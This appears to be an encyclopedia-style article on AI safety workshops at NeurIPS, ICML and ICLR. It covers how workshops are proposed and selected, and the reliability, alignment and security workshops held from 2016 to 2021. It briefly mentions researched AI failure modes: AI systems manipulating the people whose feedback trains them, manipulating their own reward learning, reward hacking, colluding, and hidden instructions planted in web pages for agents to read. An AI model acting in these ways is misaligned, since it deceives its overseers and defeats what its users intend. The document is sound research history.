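# Safety workshops and tracks at major machine learning conferences

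## How machine learning conferences are organized and where safety fits

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers publish mostly at conferences, and the three largest general ones are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each meets once a year for about a week. Since the mid-2010s, all three have also hosted work on AI safety, which is research on preventing harm from AI systems, from unreliable behaviour in everyday use to catastrophe. Some of that work appears among the conferences' peer-reviewed papers, but much of it appears in workshops, which are one-day meetings on a single theme that volunteers run alongside the main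 conference. Whether this has connected safety research to the rest of machine learning or only given it a separate venue depends a good deal on how the conferences work.

### The three conferences

NeurIPS began in 1987, and NeurIPS (2026) describes its foundation as a non-profit corporation that exists mainly to host the conference. The 2025 meeting took place in San Diego, with a small second site in Mexico City. NeurIPS (2025) reported 21,575 submitted papers, 5,290 accepted papers and about 26,400 registrations, though its registration figures by site add up to roughly 27,300. Fifteen years earlier, 1,354 people attended. The 2026 meeting runs from 6 to 12 December in Sydney, with satellites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December.

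ICML (2026) received 24,661 submissions for its July meeting in Seoul and accepted 6,552. General registration sold out for the first time. On opening day, 20,456 people were registered in person and 2,333 online, compared with a total of more than 8,000 the year before.

ICLR is the youngest of these conferences. According to the encyclopedia article *International Conference on Learning Representations*, it was founded in 2012 by Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). It has used open peer review since its first meeting in 2013. For its April 2026 meeting in Rio de Janeiro, ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 submissions, 5,357 acceptances and 9,954 participants. Submissions rose 68% from the previous year, while participation fell from 11,137.

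Submission counts also overstate how much new research there is. ICLR (2026) reported that many submissions cited works that do not exist, an error typical of text from large language models (LLMs), and it rejected every confirmed case. NeurIPS (2026) ran the AI-text detector Pangram on the 969 submissions to its position paper track, which accepts papers arguing for a viewpoint and had banned AI drafting. In 273 of them, Pangram found AI-generated text in every passage it checked. It flagged only about 1% of the papers ICLR accepted in 2026, so AI-generated text may be mostly in position papers, or in papers that reviewers reject.

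### Why conferences carry the papers

Computer science conferences review full papers and publish the ones they accept, whereas in most sciences a conference talk previews work that is later published in a journal. Machine learning researchers keep this practice partly because it is fast. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS set a submission deadline of 6 May and a decision date of 24 September, twenty weeks later, with presentations in December. A rejected paper can be submitted to the next of the three conferences within months. Journals review papers on a rolling schedule, with no fixed decision date.

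The audience is also at the conferences. NeurIPS now runs a journal track so that papers from three machine learning and statistics journals can get "increased visibility" at the meeting (NeurIPS, 2026). The track took 88 papers for 2026, compared with the 5,290 that NeurIPS accepted for its own proceedings in 2025.

The prestige of these conferences is also self-reinforcing. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* (2026) describes how Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a policy research centre, use accepted NeurIPS papers to track the world's elite AI researchers. The number of distinct NeurIPS authors grew from 9,617 in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025. Once employers and analysts treat a NeurIPS paper as a mark of standing, young researchers have little reason to publish in slower venues. It is therefore hard to build an academic career on a safety topic if reviewers at these conferences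 don't accept papers on it.

### The programme of a conference week

NeurIPS in Sydney follows a common order. Sponsoring companies have an expo day on 6 December, tutorials fill 7 December, the main conference runs from 8 to 10 December, and workshops and competitions take the last two days. The formats differ in who controls entry and what record they leave.

| Format | What it is | Who decides what gets in | Formal publication |
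|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | Peer-reviewed research papers | Program chairs, through area chairs and reviewers | Yes, in the proceedings |
| Datasets and Benchmarks track | Peer-reviewed datasets, benchmarks and evaluation methods (NeurIPS only) | The track's own chairs, through a similar review | Yes, in the proceedings |
| Workshop | A one-day meeting on one theme | Workshop chairs pick the workshops; each workshop's organizers pick its papers and speakers | Usually none |
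| Tutorial | Teaching on a topic by experts | Tutorial chairs, from proposals | None |
| Invited talk | A lecture to the whole conference | The conference organizers, by invitation | None |
| Competition | A shared task on which teams submit entries | Competition chairs, from proposals | None for the entries; organizers may write a paper about the results |
| Side event | A meeting timed to coincide with the conference | Its hosts alone | None through the conference |

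The main track counts most for academic careers. Several reviewers read each paper, the authors reply, and an area chair (a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers) weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs and program chairs then compare decisions across batches. The NeurIPS organizers tell area chairs in *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) that their judgment "largely determines our program." ICLR accidentally tested that influence in its 2026 cycle. After someone scraped and leaked the identities of reviewers and authors, the organizers froze the discussion, reset all scores to their values before the authors' replies, and gave every paper to a new area chair. Acceptances still tracked reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years.

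NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that space played a negligible role in that year's main-track acceptances, which ended up comfortably below the venue's capacity. Acceptance rates depend on whether withdrawn submissions are counted. ICLR's 2026 rate was 27.4% of all valid submissions, including 5,042 withdrawn ones, but 39% of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision.

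Most accepted papers are presented as posters, with an author standing beside a printed summary and discussing it with passersby. In 2025, NeurIPS had 87 oral presentations and 5,290 posters. A safety paper in the main track therefore carries the full credential of acceptance but may not draw a large audience.

NeurIPS began the Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 and renamed it Evaluations and Datasets for 2026. It shares the main track's timeline and overall review process (NeurIPS, 2026), and authors cannot submit the same paper to both. One of the four best-paper awards in 2025 went to a paper from this track, which suggests that the organizers do not consider it less important than the main track. The track is relevant to safety because tests of whether a model behaves dangerously are evaluation methods, and authors can publish them there without inventing a new algorithm.

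In its call for proposals, NeurIPS (2025) described workshops as an informal place to discuss work in progress. It asked for seven to nine hours of sessions and said it expected some form of community building. The conference judges only the plan for the day, and for 2026 it accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals (NeurIPS, 2026). Each group of organizers then issues its own call for papers and chooses which to accept, so a handful of volunteers can decide what counts as good work on their theme.

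Most workshops are non-archival, meaning that they do not formally publish the papers they accept. Archival venues, such as the main tracks, publish papers permanently and generally refuse work that another archival venue has already published. An author can therefore present an early version at a non-archival workshop, collect criticism, and still submit the finished paper to a main track. However, workshop papers have lower standing than main-track papers. The Munich Center for Machine Learning, MCML (2026), for example, counted the two separately when it announced 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026, listing 94 main papers and 16 workshop papers.

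The remaining official formats are small by comparison, and organizers are selective about what they include. NeurIPS (2026) picked 19 tutorials from 62 proposals, based on scientific merit and the presenters' expertise. It also invited 13 speakers across its three sites and selected 16 competitions. Because these formats have few slots and a general audience, they are a fair indicator of what the organizers think everyone in the field should hear about.

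Companies, charities and research groups also hold side events near the venue during conference week, because the people they want to attend are already in town. These events are outside the official program. NeurIPS (2025) warned attendees that it neither authorizes nor endorses any event missing from its website. No review committee oversees side events, and hosts can limit them to people they invite.

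### What "safety" has meant at these venues

At least five kinds of research have gone under the word, and researchers in one of them often know little about the others.

The sense of "safety" closest to ordinary machine learning is reliability, together with robustness, which is a model's ability to keep working on unusual, shifted or deliberately hostile inputs. A medical classifier that works on images from one hospital's scanner but fails on another's has a robustness problem, and people can want it fixed without having any view about the future of AI.

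Researchers working on fairness and social harm study who gets hurt when a system works more or less as built, such as when a hiring model penalizes women or a police state uses face recognition. NeurIPS addresses part of this concern in its review process, which had 641 ethics reviewers and 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025. Fairness researchers also have their own conference, FAccT.

Security researchers assume an attacker, who may steal a model, poison its training data, or hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read. Alignment researchers study how to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, which is difficult even without an attacker. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Unlike the other categories, it is a possible outcome rather than a set of techniques. A researcher may study robustness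 or alignment because of existential risk and never mention it in the paper, so a count based on titles and abstracts will tend to understate how common that motive is.

Safety topics overlap. One workshop at ICLR 2026 listed a topic called "Safety and Trustworthiness in LLM Agents" that combined reliability and alignment, including planning failures, the alignment of long-horizon goals with user intent, and the auditing of agents in real use. The word "alignment" also has a meaning outside safety research. The same conference hosted a workshop on representational alignment, which compares how artificial and biological neural systems encode information. Its organizers counted 688 submissions to ICLR 2026 on that subject, up from 303 two years earlier. Searching for "alignment" to measure the growth of safety research would therefore include many papers from a different field.

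Anyone claiming that "safety" has entered the mainstream needs to specify what they mean by the word. The 2025 NeurIPS call for workshops listed "Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence" among its example topics, but not safety or alignment. This is only weak evidence of neglect, because the call was also open to any topic of interest to an appreciable fraction of the community.

### Bridges and enclaves

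A bridge is a venue that moves people, papers or topics between safety research and the rest of machine learning, while an enclave is one where safety researchers mainly meet one another, with little movement in or out. An enclave can still be useful, because researchers in a young field may need a day when nobody asks them to defend its premises again, and NeurIPS wants workshops to form communities. But only a bridge changes what other researchers work on. Four questions help to tell the two apart, and a venue can do well on one and badly on another.

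Whether organizers and speakers come from both sides is the easiest question to check, because workshop websites list them. What they published before the workshop is a better guide than their employer, since one AI company may employ both people who study alignment and people who make models faster.

There is the least evidence on whether outsiders attend safety workshops, because the conferences report attendance only for the whole meeting, and even when a workshop is full, it isn't clear who came. People already at the conference can easily try an unfamiliar workshop. But NeurIPS held 55 workshops over two days in San Diego, so each competed with more than two dozen others, and people with one free day will mostly pick their own subject. The 2026 split across three continents narrows the choice further. As ICML neared its attendance cap in 2026, it reserved places for authors, sponsors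 and workshop organizers, which left few for people who were just curious (ICML, 2026).

Matching workshop papers to later proceedings by title and author can help show whether papers move into main tracks, but the timing of deadlines can make the results misleading. NeurIPS suggested 29 August 2026 as the deadline for workshop papers, nearly four months after the main-track deadline and almost a month before main-track decisions. Many workshops take work that is still under review elsewhere, so a paper that appears in both places in the same December may have gone to the main track first. Matches at later conferences are better evidence that papers moved from workshops to main tracks, but the rate still needs to be compared with that of workshops on other subjects, since main tracks accept roughly a quarter of all submissions.

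Tutorials, invited talks, prizes and the Datasets and Benchmarks track show whether safety topics have entered the general programme, because the people who choose them answer to the whole conference. ICML named AI safety and ethics among the fields of its six invited speakers for 2026. NeurIPS described its 2026 talks as covering foundations, science and mathematics, and the ethical, social and environmental impact of AI. That last theme fits the social-harm sense of safety far better than alignment or existential risk. Yet when NeurIPS (2026) asked for tutorials on technical ideas behind many recent papers, it gave "training and alignment techniques" as an example, alongside new architectures. A method can thus become standard teaching material while the concern that led some people to develop it remains a workshop topic.

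## How a workshop gets onto the programme

The organizers of a safety workshop must get the conference to accept their proposal before anyone can submit papers to the workshop. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each appoint workshop chairs, who publish a call for written proposals and choose among them months before the conference. For 2026, NeurIPS had six chairs, ICLR four and ICML two.

### The written proposal

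Calls for workshop proposals closed on 10 October 2025 for ICLR in April 2026, on 13 February for ICML in July, and on 6 June for NeurIPS in December. ICLR planned to notify applicants by 1 December and ICML by 20 March, so a team rejected by one conference had at least ten weeks to revise its proposal for the next. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops*, Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues expected many of the good proposals they had turned down to reappear elsewhere.

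*Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues) allows three pages on the workshop and two on its organizers, and reviewers need not read past those limits. Applicants describe the topic, list their speakers and mark which ones have agreed, estimate attendance, and explain how the workshop would differ from similar recent ones. They also name the people who will review papers, ideally enough for every paper to get three reviews without anyone reviewing more than three. A team that has run the workshop before must report how many papers it received and accepted and how many people came. NeurIPS therefore has attendance figures for many individual workshops, but it doesn't publish them.

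All three conferences use similar selection criteria. Chairs want a topical problem, speakers who work on it, time for discussion, a varied team, and evidence that the team can run an event. For 2026, NeurIPS added a "Why now?" question about what the field would risk if the workshop didn't happen that year. *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals* (Araujo, Dieng and colleagues) also gives credit for opening the field to new and under-resourced researchers. It encourages each workshop to accept very short papers, such as a modest theoretical result or a fresh analysis of someone else's experiment.

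Confirmed speakers help a proposal a lot. According to Zamzmi and colleagues, the vast majority of past NeurIPS proposals had some, which made it hard to champion a proposal that had none. Famous speakers help less than applicants seem to think, and ICML warns against inviting the same "usual suspects" whatever the topic.

### Three ways of choosing

For 2026, NeurIPS invited 1,021 reviewers and recruited 353, who gave each proposal at least two reviews. The chairs then made their decisions through discussion, not just by adding up scores, and tried to balance research areas, applications and theory. Applicants received a summary of the reviews. In 2023, Lin and colleagues obtained at least three reviews of every proposal from only 127 reviewers, so each reviewer had more work than in 2026.

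ICLR kept to at least three reviews per proposal in 2026. Its 74 reviewers wrote 417 reviews, an average of 5.6 each. The chairs checked every review for fairness and errors, then compared the high-ranking proposals to limit repeated topics, speakers and organizers across the programme. Proposal authors could see the full reviews.

ICML's chairs, Neu and Paquette, write in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they used no outside reviewers, for the sake of consistency. Each of the 247 proposals was read by one of the two, who rejected it if it had a clear shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers, an unworkable schedule, vague roles for the organizers or a topic of no evident interest to ICML's audience. The chairs grouped the remaining 70 or so by topic, read them all again, and cut the list to 44 over several video calls. They were confident that all 70 would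 have made great workshops, but turned down about 26 because of limited space, overlap with other proposals and their "personal taste as scientists."

Having the same two people compare all the proposals makes the standard more even. But a proposal on an unfamiliar subject had only one reader in the first round. If that reader misjudged it, no one else could object, whereas at NeurIPS and ICLR a second or third reviewer might have done so. The conferences differ less in the last round, because the chairs at all three make the final choice and can pass over a well-reviewed proposal for the sake of balance.

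### Conflicts of interest and limits on organizers

NeurIPS and ICLR have conflict-of-interest rules for the people who choose workshops. Workshop chairs may not organize a workshop or give an invited talk at one, though they may submit papers. Reviewers may not assess a proposal that lists them as an organizer or speaker, and they may not later accept an invitation to speak at a workshop they reviewed. Neither chairs nor reviewers may influence a decision about a team that includes someone from their organization. For a large corporation, this covers every employee worldwide, so a Google researcher in London may not review a proposal from a team with a Google researcher in California.

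Organizers may introduce their workshop and moderate a panel, but they may not give a talk at it or assess papers from their own organization. For 2026, NeurIPS also barred organizers from submitting papers to their own workshop, along with anyone who has a personal conflict of interest, such as an organizer's PhD student or postdoc. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025* (Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou) did not include this rule. ICML's call for workshops has no section on conflicts of interest. Because there are only two chairs, a strict rule would sometimes leave one of them to decide alone.

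All three conferences now cap a team at eight organizers, and NeurIPS and ICML recommend five or six. NeurIPS and ICLR also limit each person to two proposals as an organizer, and ICLR applies the same limit to speakers. If someone exceeds the limit at NeurIPS, the chairs may reject that person's proposals without review unless all the co-organizers agree to remove the person from all of them. NeurIPS counted five breaches in 2026. ICML sets no fixed limit on proposals per person, but it asks applicants to declare their other proposals and discourages "advisory panels" of people who won't do much.

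In 2025 the NeurIPS chairs complained about large teams but did not limit their size. That year's satellite meeting in Mexico City included a workshop on socially responsible and trustworthy foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). NeurIPS listed 18 people on its team, and the present rule would allow only eight.

### From acceptance to the workshop's own papers

The number of workshops depends on the number of rooms. NeurIPS asked its 2026 applicants to rank Sydney, Paris and Atlanta as locations, and nearly all the successful teams got their first choice. The acceptance rate was 21.5% for Sydney, 23.6% for Atlanta and 25.4% for Paris. The chairs attribute the spread to differences in demand and available rooms.

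An accepted team gets one room, standard audio equipment, space for posters and five free registrations. *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* offers no money for travel, but workshops may raise funds elsewhere to bring in speakers.

The team then issues its own call for papers. One example is the 2025 NeurIPS workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal computations to explain its behaviour. *Call for Papers Open! Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025* (Neel, 2025) announced on 13 July that the workshop would accept papers of up to four or nine pages until 22 August, the date NeurIPS had suggested, and asked for volunteer reviewers. That left a month for reviewing, because NeurIPS required all workshops to send out decisions by 22 September.

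*Workshops at ICLR 2025* (Sui, Alquier and colleagues) adds up the organizers' own estimates and reports a total of 3,685 expected submissions to 40 workshops, or about 92 each.

The mandatory deadline for decisions on papers gives authors time to arrange travel, and at ICLR it also matters to those applying for financial help. NeurIPS set it at 29 September for 2026 and says it may withhold free tickets from late workshops and cancel those whose organizers stop responding. ICML set 15 May, only three weeks after the date it suggested for submissions, and organizers under pressure to attract papers have a reason to delay. *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026), an ICML workshop, extended its submission deadline twice, to 8 May, and promised decisions by 22 May, a week after ICML's published limit. ICML may have moved the limit since publishing it.

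NeurIPS also tells organizers to keep out finished work, including anything presented at the main conference. In 2026, main-track decisions were due five days before workshop decisions on submitted papers, so organizers had little time to find out which of their papers the main conference had accepted. ICLR asks only that workshops not be primarily a venue for published work.

### How many proposals succeed

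The number of workshop proposals has grown faster than the number of rooms. The table gives the conferences' official counts and the rates computed from them. The earliest ICLR figures come from *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2023* (Walcott-Bryant, Cintas and colleagues, 2022) and include five fully virtual workshops. The 2024 NeurIPS figures come from *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024).

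| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | Proposal acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 167 | 58 | 34.7% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27.5% |
| NeurIPS 2025, San Diego | Not given | 55 held | Unknown |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 valid (477 received) | 102 | 22.5% of valid (21.4% of received) |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 17.8% |
| ICLR 2023 | 51 | 26 | 51.0% |
| ICLR 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19.4% |
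| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 32.8% |
| ICLR 2026 | 135 valid (151 received) | 40 | 29.6% of valid (26.5% of received) |

NeurIPS reported how many workshops took place in 2025 but not how many teams applied. Its Mexico City site hosted eight more, which shouldn't be counted in the same row because they had a separate call with an October deadline.

As with papers, the ICLR 2026 acceptance rate depends on what the count includes. ICLR compares the 151 proposals it received with 122 the year before, which suggests that the 2025 figure also covers everything received. On that basis the rate fell by about six percentage points. Dividing by the 135 valid proposals instead gives a fall of only three points. ICML's count of 247 leaves out a handful of withdrawn and summarily rejected proposals, so the 2026 rates are best compared using valid proposals: 17.8% at ICML, 22.5% at NeurIPS and 29.6% at ICLR.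 ICML's main track accepted about 27% of submissions that year, so it was harder to get a workshop accepted there than a paper.

These rates are a poor measure of the quality of proposals. ICLR's rose from 19% to 33% between 2024 and 2025, even though more teams applied, because the conference added a second day of workshops and doubled the number of places.

A team that submits to more than one conference also has better odds than any single row suggests. If the three 2026 decisions were independent, a proposal sent to each conference in turn would have had about a 55% chance of being accepted by at least one. The true figure for an average proposal is probably lower, because all three decisions depend on the quality of the same proposal.

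### What the rules mean for a safety workshop

ICML's advice to applicants gives "AI Safety" as an example of a topic that may interest many people but won't distinguish a proposal from its competitors. It suggests "Uncertainty Representation under Distribution Shifts" instead, meaning how a model should represent its uncertainty when its data no longer resemble its training data. This is sensible advice for a competitive process, but it also steers applicants towards safety topics concerned with reliability, and someone worried about existential risk may find it harder to name that concern in the title.

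A narrower title helps less when many other proposals use the same one. Neu and Paquette found some variation of "agentic AI," meaning systems that take actions on a user's behalf, in the titles of "no less than 60 submissions," about a quarter of the total, and many of these also shared invited speakers. Eight of the workshops ICML accepted have "agent" or "agentic" in their titles, and three of those are about safety or failures. If the chairs counted titles the same way, at most about 13% of the agent proposals were accepted, compared with at least 19% of the rest. A team working on the safety of agents was competing in the most crowded part of the field. The same was true of teams working on language models at NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024, when the chairs turned away strong proposals on that topic.

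The number of safety workshops a conference can accept depends partly on whether its chairs treat safety as one topic or several. When strong proposals overlap, ICLR picks one and may offer to put the rejected team in touch with the accepted one. NeurIPS may take one or two. In 2024 it accepted both "Safe Generative AI" and "Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents," which chairs who saw safety as one topic might have treated as duplicates.

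Conferences differ in how they treat returning workshops. NeurIPS and ICLR say that belonging to a series neither helps nor hurts a proposal, but they expect some new organizers each time. ICML prefers first or second editions, and when an old team and a new one proposed the same topic in 2026, its chairs decided case by case. ICML's preference makes it hard for a safety community to count on meeting there every year, but a series can move to another conference. ICML accepted the second workshop on "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond" for July 2026, and NeurIPS accepted the third for December.

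The limits on organizers probably push safety workshops to connect the safety community with other researchers, though in 2026 it is too early to tell. A well-known alignment researcher can now join only two NeurIPS proposals, so other teams have to recruit someone else, perhaps from outside the safety community. NeurIPS also marks down teams from a single institution. But the cap also applies to the few people who know both communities well and could have linked several workshops, and a team of eight has fewer places for outsiders than a team of 18. The ban on papers from organizers' own students will hurt most in a small specialty, where a handful of supervisors may train a large share of potential authors.

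It isn't possible to tell whether chairs favour or disfavour safety proposals, because conferences publish the titles they accept but most rejected proposals stay private. The count of agentic titles at ICML is unusual in drawing on the whole pool of proposals. ICLR refers new applicants only to the previous year's successful proposals. If safety workshops become more common, it could be because chairs like them better or because more people propose them. Telling these apart would require at least the titles of the rejected proposals.

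## Workshops on reliability, robustness and safe reinforcement learning, 2016 to 2021

In June 2016, a group of safety researchers ran an ICML workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. Their approach matched the advice ICML gave ten years later, which was to propose a workshop on uncertainty under distribution shift rather than on "AI Safety". Through 2021, most of the workshops that followed theirs also treated safety largely as a matter of reliability.

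### Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild

Six people organized the first workshop, held in New York on 23 June 2016. Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang were at Stanford, Tom Dietterich at Oregon State University and Adrian Weller at Cambridge. Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied how to align AI systems more capable than people. Steinhardt (2016), in *CfP: ICML Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, asked for papers on robustness, adaptation to changes in a system's environment, and monitoring, meaning whether people can tell that a large system still works and step in when it doesn't. He gave self-driving cars and surgical assistants as the applications.

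Several of his questions also apply to much more powerful systems. He asked how an autonomous agent should act in "radically new contexts" when it is unsure of its loss function, the formula that scores its mistakes. The new context could be an unfamiliar road layout for a self-driving car or, for a system with wide freedom to act, any option its designers did not foresee when they wrote its objective. Such unforeseen options are a central worry in alignment. He also asked what to do when the training data depends on the system's own behaviour. A recommender system influences what its users click on, and a more capable system might manipulate the people whose feedback trains it.

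The MIRI organizers discussed these worries openly elsewhere. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas for keeping increasingly intelligent and autonomous systems aligned with their operators' interests. Steinhardt took a middle course as a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published the same month as the workshop. The paper defined its subject as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Like robustness, accidents can matter to people with no view about superhuman AI.

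The second workshop took place in Barcelona on 9 December 2016 at NIPS, as NeurIPS was then called. *CfP: NIPS workshop on Reliable Machine Learning* (Steinhardt, 2016) added two themes, awareness (a system's ability to recognize its own limits) and value learning (working out what people want when it is hard to write down). The description in the conference's workshop book (NIPS, 2016) left out value learning. Organizers write this description for their proposal, before they call for papers, so they may have added the topic later. The programme did cover value learning, with a talk by Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, on "Learning Reliable Objectives."

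Most of the other speakers were not known for work on long-term risk. Martin Zinkevich and D. Sculley of Google discussed rules and tests for machine learning in commercial products, Mykel Kochenderfer described a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and Ian Goodfellow spoke about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which co-sponsored the workshop, counted 29 papers and described them all as about AI safety. It used the term broadly, since the contributed talks included one on exploitable bugs in machine learning software and another on a debugging tool. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) picked out three of the workshop's papers as relevant to long-term safety, though others may have been relevant too. In one, Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied an agent that learns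 its reward function while trying to earn reward, which can give it an incentive to manipulate what it learns. In another, Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell examined the drawbacks of giving robots an incentive to obey.

The third and last workshop, at ICML in 2017, kept robustness, awareness and adaptation as its themes. According to ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, human monitoring was now something to consider within each theme, and value learning was no longer included. Value learning got its own workshop four months later.

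### How the subject divided

From late 2017, separate workshops took over the different parts of the original programme. The table gives their dates and the sizes on record.

| Workshop | Conference and date | Recorded size |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | ICML, 23 June 2016 | Unknown |
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | NIPS, 9 December 2016 | 29 papers |
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | ICML, August 2017 | Unknown |
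| Machine Learning and Computer Security | NIPS, 8 December 2017 | Unknown |
| Aligned Artificial Intelligence | NIPS, 9 December 2017 | Unknown |
| Security in Machine Learning | NeurIPS, 7 December 2018 | 27 new papers, 3 already accepted elsewhere |
| Safe Machine Learning | ICLR, 6 May 2019 | 35 papers, about 100 people |
| Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning | ICML, 14 June 2019 | Unknown |
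| Safety and Robustness in Decision Making | NeurIPS, 13 December 2019 | Unknown |
| Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning | ICML, 17 July 2020 | At least 125 posters |
| Cooperative AI | NeurIPS, 12 December 2020 | 20 papers, 4 spotlight talks |
| Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning | ICML, 23 July 2021 | 108 papers |
| Cooperative AI | NeurIPS, 14 December 2021 | 35 papers |

These counts include only accepted papers, so they don't show how selective the workshops were. The 2020 and 2021 workshops were held online, with posters presented over video, so the organizers could accept more posters than would have fit in a room.

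Aligned Artificial Intelligence addressed long-term concerns most directly. Three of its five organizers had run the workshop in Barcelona, and Dragan joined them. NeurIPS's *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* divided value alignment into learning rewards that reflect human preferences, engineering reliable systems, and coping with the limited rationality and information of both AI systems and their users. Reliability, the heading for all the topics in 2016, was now one part of alignment.

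Two of its talks connected alignment to established fields. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a report from Krakovna's blog, Goodfellow argued that an advanced agent might inadvertently seek out adversarial examples for its own reward function, meaning situations that score highly but that nobody wanted. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, compared writing an objective for an AI system to writing a contract, which never covers every contingency and leaves each party with an incentive to exploit the gaps.

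Researchers working on attacks met separately, at two security workshops that Steinhardt helped to organize. The organizers of the second invited experts in computer security, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) and the social effects of technology (NeurIPS, 2018). Its papers covered malware detection, poisoned training data, password guessing and the law on attacking models. In one paper closer to alignment, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind searched for rare situations in which a trained agent fails catastrophically.

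The organizers of Safe Machine Learning wanted to bring the field back together by having researchers on near-term and long-term safety look for overlaps, according to ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*. They divided the field into specification (stating what a system is for), robustness, and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in use). They listed fairness alongside reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend. The reviewers listed by ICLR (2019) included the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, and Solon Barocas, who works on fairness.

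The papers were less balanced. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, classified 5 of the 35 accepted papers as long-term safety or value alignment and 14 as work on adversarial examples. She explained that half of the near-term submissions were about adversarial examples, so the imbalance mostly came from the submissions.

The workshop Safety and Robustness in Decision Making used "safety" in a narrower sense. NeurIPS (2019) described its aim as safe interaction with users and good performance despite noise, changing environments and inaccurate models. Speakers discussed driving policies at Ford, unfair rankings in search engines and robots that learn from demonstrations.

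The Uncertainty and Robustness series was larger and even closer to ordinary machine learning. Dietterich, who had helped start the 2016 workshop, organized all three editions with Yixuan Li, Balaji Lakshminarayanan and Dan Hendrycks, among others. Many research groups already worked on the topics that ICML (2019) listed for the first edition, such as anomaly detection and probabilistic neural networks. OATML (2020), an Oxford group that specializes in uncertainty, presented several papers at the 2020 edition.

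The Cooperative AI workshops focused on how AI agents could work with people and with each other, rather than on the reliability of single systems. The organizers wanted agents that could understand others, communicate, make credible commitments and negotiate agreements (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2020). They also asked for research on the harms of cooperative skill, including collusion and coercion. Speakers included James Fearon, a political scientist who studies war and cooperation between states. In 2021, the organizers added a scheme that paired junior authors with senior researchers before the paper deadline (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Cooperative AI Workshops*, 2021).

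### The technical problems the workshops shared

Four problems came up repeatedly. They are related because, to act safely, a system must be able to estimate how reliable its predictions are, including in situations it hasn't encountered before.

**Calibration.** A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a classifier chooses between two diagnoses for 100 medical scans. It is 90% confident about 60 of them and gets 48 right. It is 60% confident about the other 40 and gets 24 right. Its accuracy on the less certain scans is 24/40, or 60%, which is what it claimed. On the more certain scans it is 48/60, or 80%, ten points less than it claimed. Researchers often summarize these gaps as the expected calibration error, which weights each gap by its share of the cases:

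(60/100) × |0.80 − 0.90| + (40/100) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.06

A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the scores behind the model's confidence by a constant chosen on separate data and leaves the diagnoses unchanged. With two diagnoses, the score for a confidence of *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and dividing it by about 1.6 turns 90% into 80%. The same division turns 60% into about 56%, which is slightly too low for the less certain scans, but the overall error falls from 0.06 to about 0.015.

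This correction only works for data similar to the data used to choose the constant. If a hospital with a different scanner uses the model, predictions with 80% confidence may be right only half the time.

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify inputs that are unlike a model's training data. ICML's organizers gave the example of a network trained on handwritten digits that confidently labels a picture of a cat as a number. Such a network typically divides 100% of its confidence among the ten digits and has no way to answer "none of these." A detector gives each input a score, such as the model's highest confidence, and sends the input to a person if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also rejects more ordinary ones. Methods also rank differently on different datasets, which led Fahim Tajwar and colleagues to ask,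 in the title of a paper accepted at the 2021 workshop, whether there was any "true state-of-the-art."

An **adversarial example** is an input chosen to make a model err. In the standard version, the attacker looks for a small change δ to an image *x* that maximizes the model's loss L(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), where *f* is the model, *y* is the correct label, and the size of δ may not exceed a limit ε. Defenders can train the model on the worst changes they find. They can also try to prove that no change within the limit will cause a mistake. Sven Gowal and colleagues presented one method for proving this, interval bound propagation, at the 2018 security workshop. It passes a range of values through each layer of the network instead of a single value. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no attack within the limit can succeed.

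Real attackers aren't limited to small changes to an existing image. At the Safe Machine Learning workshop, Goodfellow urged researchers to study attacks that go beyond such changes, and a panel also asked for more realistic threat models.

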